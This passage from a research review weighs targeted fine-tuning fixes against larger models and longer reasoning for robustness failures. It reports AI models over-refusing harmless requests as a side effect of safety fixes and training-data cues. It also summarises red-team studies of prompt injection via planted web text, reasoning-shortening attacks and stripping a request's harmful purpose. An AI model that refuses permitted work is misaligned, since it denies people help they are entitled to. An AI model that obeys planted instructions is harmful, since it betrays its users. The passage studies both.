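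### Damage to other abilities

Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes the agents' fixes as improving the targeted tests "without degrading capabilities", but the detailed results are less reassuring. Chen and colleagues tested each winning method on general knowledge, school mathematics and following exact instructions. General knowledge scores stayed level or improved in eight of the ten cases and mathematics scores in seven, but the mathematics score fell by 10 points after the fix for exploiting rewards.

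Instruction-following fell in all ten cases. In five of them, including deception and jailbreaks, the loss was between 9.5 and 12 points. None of these drops was statistically significant by itself, because the test had only 200 prompts and the check could miss any loss smaller than about 11 to 13 points. But if the fixes had no effect, ten falls out of ten would occur only about once in a thousand times. (The real chance is somewhat higher, because several of the fixes used the same original model.)

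This side effect may arise because many of the fixes train a model to disregard something in its prompt, such as a user's opinion or an instruction hidden in a document. The model can easily start disregarding instructions it should follow as well. In 63% of their methods, the agents tried to limit this risk by including ordinary examples or a penalty meant to preserve general abilities.

Refusing too much is another common side effect. In the experiment with single jailbreak tests, the agents also had to keep the model from refusing harmless requests. On one test, methods that broke this rule achieved 80.1% of the possible improvement, while those that followed it achieved 28.6%. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests. Without a check on harmless requests, a developer would have picked a model that refused most requests.

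Chen and colleagues found the same conflict in larger models when the agents worked on ten failures together. The score was the share of failures that improved multiplied by the geometric mean improvement among them. An agent could therefore score 20 by improving all ten failures by 20% or five of them by 40%.

| | GLM-4 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Average audit score, before → after (lower is better) | 6.20 → 4.92 | 6.54 → 4.30 |
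| Best overall score that passed every check | 21.6 | 38.7 |
| Best overall score without the checks | 48.0 | 54.4 |
| Rejected methods | 73 | 90 |
| Rejected at least partly for refusing too much | 69 | 84 |

Fixing one failure seldom made another much worse. Among the scored methods, 116 of 340 for the 32B model and 141 of 227 for the 72B model improved all ten failures. Helping with harmful projects was the failure that most often got worse, under 135 of the 32B methods, but mostly by too little to be significant. The main conflict was between safety and helpfulness. Even the two winning methods only just passed the check on refusals, and that check used the audit conversations instead of everyday requests, so the models may still have become slightly less helpful.

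When the agents worked on a single failure, the score would not have shown any damage to the other nine. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that consistency training, one fix for sycophancy, can reinforce bad tendencies a model already has.

### Incidental cues in training data

A fix can also cause new failures through details its designers did not notice. Developers assemble post-training data from separate blocks, each meant to teach one behaviour, such as writing code or correcting false claims. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chunky Post-Training* that models learn to recognise a block by its incidental features and then apply its behaviour wherever those features appear.

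Suppose a block of training data contains 1,000 questions of the form "Is X true?", all about false claims, and the rest of the data rarely use this form. A model that answers "No" to every such question fits the data perfectly. Murray and colleagues found this kind of error in Claude Haiku 4.5. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a harmless programming request that mentioned invoices and vouchers. GPT-5.1 answered a list of plans for different weather with a computer program, apparently because the sentences began with "if".

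The researchers built an automatic search to find such errors. A language model writes prompts that combine a few features, such as a topic or phrasing style, and another model scores each response from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails. The search favours features that appeared in high-scoring prompts. If one feature appeared in two prompts that scored 90 and 70, and another in a single prompt that scored 40, the next round uses the first feature four times as often.

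The table shows how many of the 75 final results of each search were real failures.

| | Refuses a harmless request | Wrongly contradicts the user | Ignores distress or other needs | Unneeded code | Unneeded mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 52% | 12% | 28% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 39% | 91% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1% | 9% | 39% | 32% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 23% | 63% | 0% | 4% |
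| Gemini 3 | 13% | 12% | 88% | 12% | 8% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100% | 13% | 60% | 4% | 24% |
| Tülu 3 | 97% | 85% | 100% | 47% | 13% |

A figure of 100% means that the search ended with 75 harmless prompts that the model refused, so these rates don't measure how often the failures occur in everyday use. The failures were repeatable, though. When Murray and colleagues reworded the most effective prompts 20 times each and ran every version 100 times, most kinds of failure still occurred in tens of per cent of responses, only slightly less often than with the original wording.

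Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are Anthropic's small, medium and large tiers. Opus did much better than the other two on refusals and unjustified contradictions. But it produced unneeded code about as often as Haiku and twice as often as Sonnet, and it ignored the user's needs more than three times as often as Haiku. In one case, a user wrote that they had accidentally locked a child in a room, and Opus treated the message as a riddle. Sonnet did worst on this kind of failure.

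Even the large difference in refusals may not be due to size. Opus 4.5 was the first model to receive the broader alignment training that Kutasov and colleagues describe, while Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were the two that Anthropic trained on scenarios like those in the test.

The evidence about the cause is more direct for Tülu 3, because its developers released all of its training data. Murray and colleagues traced many of the model's failures to particular patterns in its fine-tuning examples, and found that later reinforcement learning did not easily remove them.

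One way to avoid such cues is to train on matched pairs, which are examples that differ only in the feature that should decide the answer. One of Chen and colleagues' agents designed a fix for deception that placed true and false statements in identical surroundings, so the model could use only a statement's truth to decide whether to accept or correct it. The fix also included harmless formatting instructions that the model had to obey. About 55% of the agents' methods used matched pairs, but the researchers did not test what the pairs contributed.

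### What helps a fix carry over

The evidence for variety is the most direct. Chen and colleagues studied two different failures, changing the number of tests used to choose a fix and then measuring the result on tests the agents had not used. But their finding is about selecting a fix, and the evidence that varied training data help comes from Kutasov and colleagues' altered chat tasks, where the effect was small.

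Stated reasons had a much larger effect, and the comparison on similar scenarios is fairly well controlled. The evidence that reasons help a fix carry over to unfamiliar situations is weaker. It comes mainly from the advice data, which differed from the other training data in several ways at once, and from audits of one company's models.

Changing the objective also greatly improved results on the chosen tests, but nobody has yet checked whether the improvement extends beyond them. The sycophancy experiment would need to be repeated with the unseen test, the audit and a larger model.

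## What a larger model, longer reasoning and a targeted fix each cost

Fine-tuning a small model takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed to train a larger one. But a targeted fix also takes people's time and usually addresses one failure, while a larger model may improve at many tasks at once. A model that can already reason needs no further training to reason for longer, but each answer then takes more computation.

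### Computation for training and use

Two standard estimates give the computing work for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

training ≈ 6 × N × D FLOPs

use ≈ 2 × N FLOPs per token

A model with N parameters does about 2N operations to process one token, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training takes about 4N more operations per token to calculate how to adjust the parameters. For a mixture-of-experts model, N includes only the active parameters. These estimates leave out the computation that relates tokens to one another, which matters more in long texts.

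The table applies them to two models. The fine-tuning run has 26,000 examples, the same number as the LLaVA counting experiment, at an assumed 500 tokens each.

| | 7B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10²² FLOPs | 8.4 × 10²³ FLOPs |
| Fine-tuning on 13 million tokens | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs | 5.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs |
| Writing a 500-token answer | 7 × 10¹² FLOPs | 7 × 10¹³ FLOPs |

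Fine-tuning the 7B model takes less than a millionth of the computation needed to pretrain the 70B model, so even a thousand failed attempts at a fix would use less than 0.1% of that computation.

The larger model also uses ten times as much compute per token at inference. Each 500-token answer takes an extra 6.3 × 10¹³ FLOPs, so after about 8,700 answers the small model has saved as much compute as its fine-tuning used. The larger model's extra pretraining takes as much compute as the extra inference for about 12 billion answers.

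### Costs that the formulas leave out

This comparison is biased against the larger model, because developers rarely train one just to remove a robustness failure. They want better coding or broader factual knowledge, and any gain in robustness comes with that. Most users choose among existing models, so they pay only the higher price per token.

The comparison also leaves out most of the work that a fix requires. Somebody has to notice the failure, create training data, and check that the fix works on new examples without damaging other abilities. The next model may need the same work again. Even when a method carries over, as the AI agents' fixes did to larger models, each new model still needs its own training run and tests.

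AI agents could make this labour much cheaper. Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour, while each agent cost about $4 an hour to run. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the chips used to train and test the models. People still had to choose the failures and the tests.

### When each route is cheaper

Suppose both routes would remove the same failures. The larger model is then cheaper if

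s × T + u × V < k × F

where T is the extra cost of training it and s is the share of that cost that the developer would pay for robustness alone. The extra price per million tokens is u, and V is how many million tokens the model will process. On the other side, k is the number of failures and F is the full cost of fixing one, including repeats for later models.

For example, a company might choose between two existing models that cost $0.10 and $1.00 per million tokens. It pays nothing for their training, so T is zero. If fixing one failure in the small model costs $45,000, the two options cost the same at 50 billion tokens, or 100 million answers of 500 tokens. The larger model is cheaper below that volume and the fix is cheaper above it. With ten failures to fix, the break-even point rises to a billion answers. If agents cut the cost of one fix to $4,500, the break-even point for a single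 failure falls to 10 million answers.

A larger model makes most sense for a company with many different failures and few users, while a targeted fix makes most sense for one with a single known failure and heavy use. But the two approaches rarely work equally well. A user's wrong suggestion had almost the same effect on Gemma 3 27B as on the 4B model, so the larger model would have been poor value against that failure at any volume. Making a small model more consistent helps little if it can't do the task.

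Some developers need both a larger model and a targeted fix. A company that already uses a 70B model for its abilities pays nothing extra for its size, but fine-tuning it takes ten times as much computation per token as fine-tuning a 7B model. In adversarial training, larger models needed fewer rounds than smaller ones but still used more computation in total.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a set of GPT-3 models fine-tuned to follow instructions, is a well-known early case of fine-tuning helping more than a larger model did. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first fine-tuned GPT-3 on good answers that contractors wrote for about 13,000 prompts. They then trained a reward model on the contractors' rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts. Finally, they used the reward model for reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts,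 which required no new human labels.

The contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3B InstructGPT model to those of the original 175B GPT-3, which had about 135 times as many parameters. They preferred the 175B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3 85% of the time, and still preferred it 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

Pretraining the 175B model took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Fine-tuning the model on the written answers took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2% of the pretraining compute. The 1.3B model would have needed far less. The researchers also hired about 40 contractors. They concluded that, for their customers' tasks, this kind of training was a better investment than larger models.

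The comparison shows how much a training objective can matter, but it doesn't directly measure robustness. The original GPT-3 was trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions, whereas a developer today would normally choose between a small and a large model that have both had instruction training. The contractors judged which answer was better, not whether answers stayed the same when the wording changed, and they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

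InstructGPT improved on some related failures. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, its output included made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But it could still answer as if a false premise were true. When Ouyang and colleagues asked the 175B version why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several theories.

The training also lowered scores on some tests of reading comprehension and translation. The researchers reduced these losses by mixing in more of the original pretraining task, but the model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. Keeping a fix from damaging other abilities can therefore require extra training.

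### How quickly prices fall

A company that can wait may get a larger model's performance at a small model's price. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about $0.30 per question in early 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question.

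When prices fall 13-fold a year, a tenfold difference in price disappears in about 11 months. The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by 66% a quarter when that level is new, but by only 32% a quarter two years later. A tenfold fall would take about six months at the first rate and eighteen months at the second. The full report behind these figures, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill.

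Other estimates of how fast prices fall are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell five to ten times a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compared 21,024 listed prices with a scale of model ability and found that the price per token at a given ability fell only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. At that rate, a tenfold fall would take about four and a half years. The 95% interval is wide, from about 10% to 59% a year, and the study's price index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

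The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Roodman and Bye tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score, which suits a buyer willing to switch models. Zhu averaged over all models on sale. Zhu also examined the price per completed task, which depends on how many tokens a model uses, and could not establish that it had fallen. But those data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of the cheapest for their performance, so they are a weak test of the 13-fold estimate.

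None of these estimates covers robustness. A cheap new model may match an older one on a benchmark and still be less consistent when the wording changes, so the price of reliable answers could fall more slowly. Cheaper computation also makes fine-tuning cheaper, but it doesn't lower the wages of the people who find failures and check fixes. If those wages stay the same, falling computation prices will favour larger models over targeted fixes, unless AI agents take over much of the work.

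### Longer reasoning as a third option

A model can also use more computation on each answer by reasoning for longer. A 7B model that generates 5,000 tokens, including its reasoning, uses about as much computation as a 70B model that generates 500. Unlike a larger model, longer reasoning can be limited to the questions that need it, but users have to wait longer for those answers.

Another way to use computation at this stage is to generate several answers and compare them. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) set a single compute budget for pretraining and repeated attempts, and concluded that it is better to train on more data than would normally be best for the model's size. A model that will answer each question many times should need little compute for each answer.

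Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) discusses Toby Ord's argument that reinforcement learning helps models mainly by letting them make good use of longer outputs. If so, users pay for the improvement again with every answer. The newsletter describes this as a useful way to see the problem but argues that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly.

### Longer reasoning against attacks

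Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini resisted attacks better when they reasoned for longer. The researchers did no adversarial training against these attacks. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker filled that space with examples of wrong answers, such as the correct answer plus one. The attack succeeded more often with more examples, but for any fixed number of examples, its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

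Tests with instructions planted on web pages gave similar results. The attacker tried to make the model output the word "COMPROMISED" instead of answering a question, and longer reasoning reduced the attacker's success rate to zero in most settings.

Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the middle three and 22.6 at the highest. These averages come from only 20 successful prompts per level. Longer reasoning thus roughly doubled the number of attempts an attacker needed, but the developer would have to pay for it on every harmless request too.

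Zaremba and colleagues found two exceptions. Longer reasoning helped little when the rules were ambiguous. At every level of reasoning, an automated attacker also succeeded within a few attempts by removing the harmful purpose from a request and asking for general information on the same subject. They attribute these successes to differences between the model's rules and the grader's, so these cases may not be robustness failures.

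The other exception was an attack that made the model reason less, which worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. Developers can watch for unusually short reasoning, but a fixed reasoning setting does not guarantee that the model will reason for that long.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found the same benefit in smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. But when an attacker could see the reasoning as well as the answer, longer reasoning consistently made models less robust. One likely reason is that more text gives more chances for a mistake. If every 100 tokens of reasoning had an independent 1% chance of revealing a secret, 1,000 tokens would reveal it about 10% of the time and 10,000 about 63%.

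*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning improved robustness more in models that were already robust, and that model size did not explain this. A small amount of training on attacked inputs could therefore increase the robustness gained from each later token of reasoning, which is a reason to fix a model before lengthening its reasoning.

### Tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy

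More reasoning can also make a model worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) put distractors in the middle of very simple counting questions whose answer is always 2. In one, they tell the model that it has an apple and an orange, add irrelevant statements about probabilities, and then ask how many fruits it has.

With little or no reasoning, all the models were almost always right. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% as it reasoned for longer. The models often considered the simple answer in their written reasoning, then returned to the distractors and tried to use every number in the prompt.

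The researchers either asked for a particular amount of reasoning, or let the model choose and ranked five answers to each question by reasoning length. When DeepSeek R1 chose the length on questions with five distractors, it was right about 70% of the time in its shortest answers and 30% in its longest. Its accuracy did not decline this way when the researchers set the length, so confusion may have caused at least some of the long answers, rather than the reverse. Opus 4's accuracy declined under both methods, which is better evidence that longer reasoning itself reduced accuracy.

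Familiar wording could also mislead models. Gema and colleagues disguised trivial questions as famous paradoxes. One question described the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. OpenAI's o3 often tried to solve the paradox, and it did better when added distractors made the paradox harder to recognise.

In a more realistic task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study was the best predictor, but with longer reasoning Opus 4 relied more on sleep and stress. Adding 8 or 16 solved examples to the prompt largely corrected this. This targeted fix needs few resources, although the model has to process the examples again with every question.

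These declines occurred only on some tasks. Accuracy stayed high on ordinary arithmetic tests, and the tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize showed little decline with longer reasoning. A task that is hard for larger models is therefore not necessarily hard for models that reason longer.

Several studies from 2026 found similar effects in other settings. *SLMJury* (2026) had small models judge whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct. Raising Qwen2.5 3B's token limit from 10 to 8,192 cut its accuracy on one test from 96.0% to 85.5%, because the model followed plausible steps in the wrong solutions. The same change raised Qwen3 4B's accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6% on a test of identifying what pronouns refer to.

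A task's difficulty doesn't reliably predict whether longer reasoning will help or harm. Gema and colleagues found that it harmed performance on trivial counting questions, but *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports harm on complex questions about what people believe. More reasoning made no significant difference on two simpler tests of the same skill. Longer reasoning helped leading models much less on questions about pictures than on questions about text.

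In tests by Lee and colleagues, models reasoned for longer when distractors resembled the question, but lengthening the irrelevant text did not have this effect.

Stopping a model's reasoning at the right moment could save money and prevent mistakes. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) examines what happens when models continue after they have reasoned enough to answer correctly. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measures the resulting loss of accuracy by cutting the same reasoning off at several points and asking for an answer at each. If a model is right 90% of the time after 500 tokens but 80% after its full 2,000, the last 1,500 tokens lower its accuracy by 10 points. This measure overstates what early stopping could achieve in practice, because the researchers find the best stopping point by checking the correct answers afterwards.

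### Costs by type of failure

The table compares larger models with targeted fixes for failures where there is evidence on both. The last column is a rough judgement of computation only, because few studies report all the resources a fix requires. The tests differ, so the gains can't be compared between rows.

| Failure | Effect of size | Effect of a targeted fix | Relative cost of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
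| Changed answers after rewording | Spread fell from 22 to 11 points between Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Spread fell from 22 to 16 points in the 8B model | Low: one fine-tuning run, while the 70B model costs about nine times as much per token |
| Distraction by irrelevant text | Robustness rose up to 8B, with little difference between 14B and 32B | Score with hard distractors rose from 24.6 to 33.4 in a 4B model | Moderate: several answers per training question, and a second model to check them |
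| Agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion | Effect of the suggestion barely changed between Gemma 3 4B and 27B (27 and 26 points) | Effect fell to 15 points at both sizes | Very low: one pass through a set of questions |
| Miscounting objects | Accuracy rose from 47.3% to 48.9% between LLaVA-1.5 7B and 13B | Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.4% in the 13B model | Very low: 26,000 examples |
| Ignoring "not" in captions | No gain from larger CLIP image encoders | Multiple-choice accuracy rose from 39.2% to 54.4% | High for a fix: a language model wrote about 70 million captions |
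| Failing to reverse invented facts | No gain in naming people between 1.4B and 7B | Accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3% in the 1.4B model | Low in fine-tuning, but training on every text twice doubles the cost of pretraining |
| Deliberate attacks on spam filters | Uneven, and sometimes worse in larger models | Success of one search fell from about 50% to under 10% | Low: 0.001% of pretraining compute, with more needed for new attacks |
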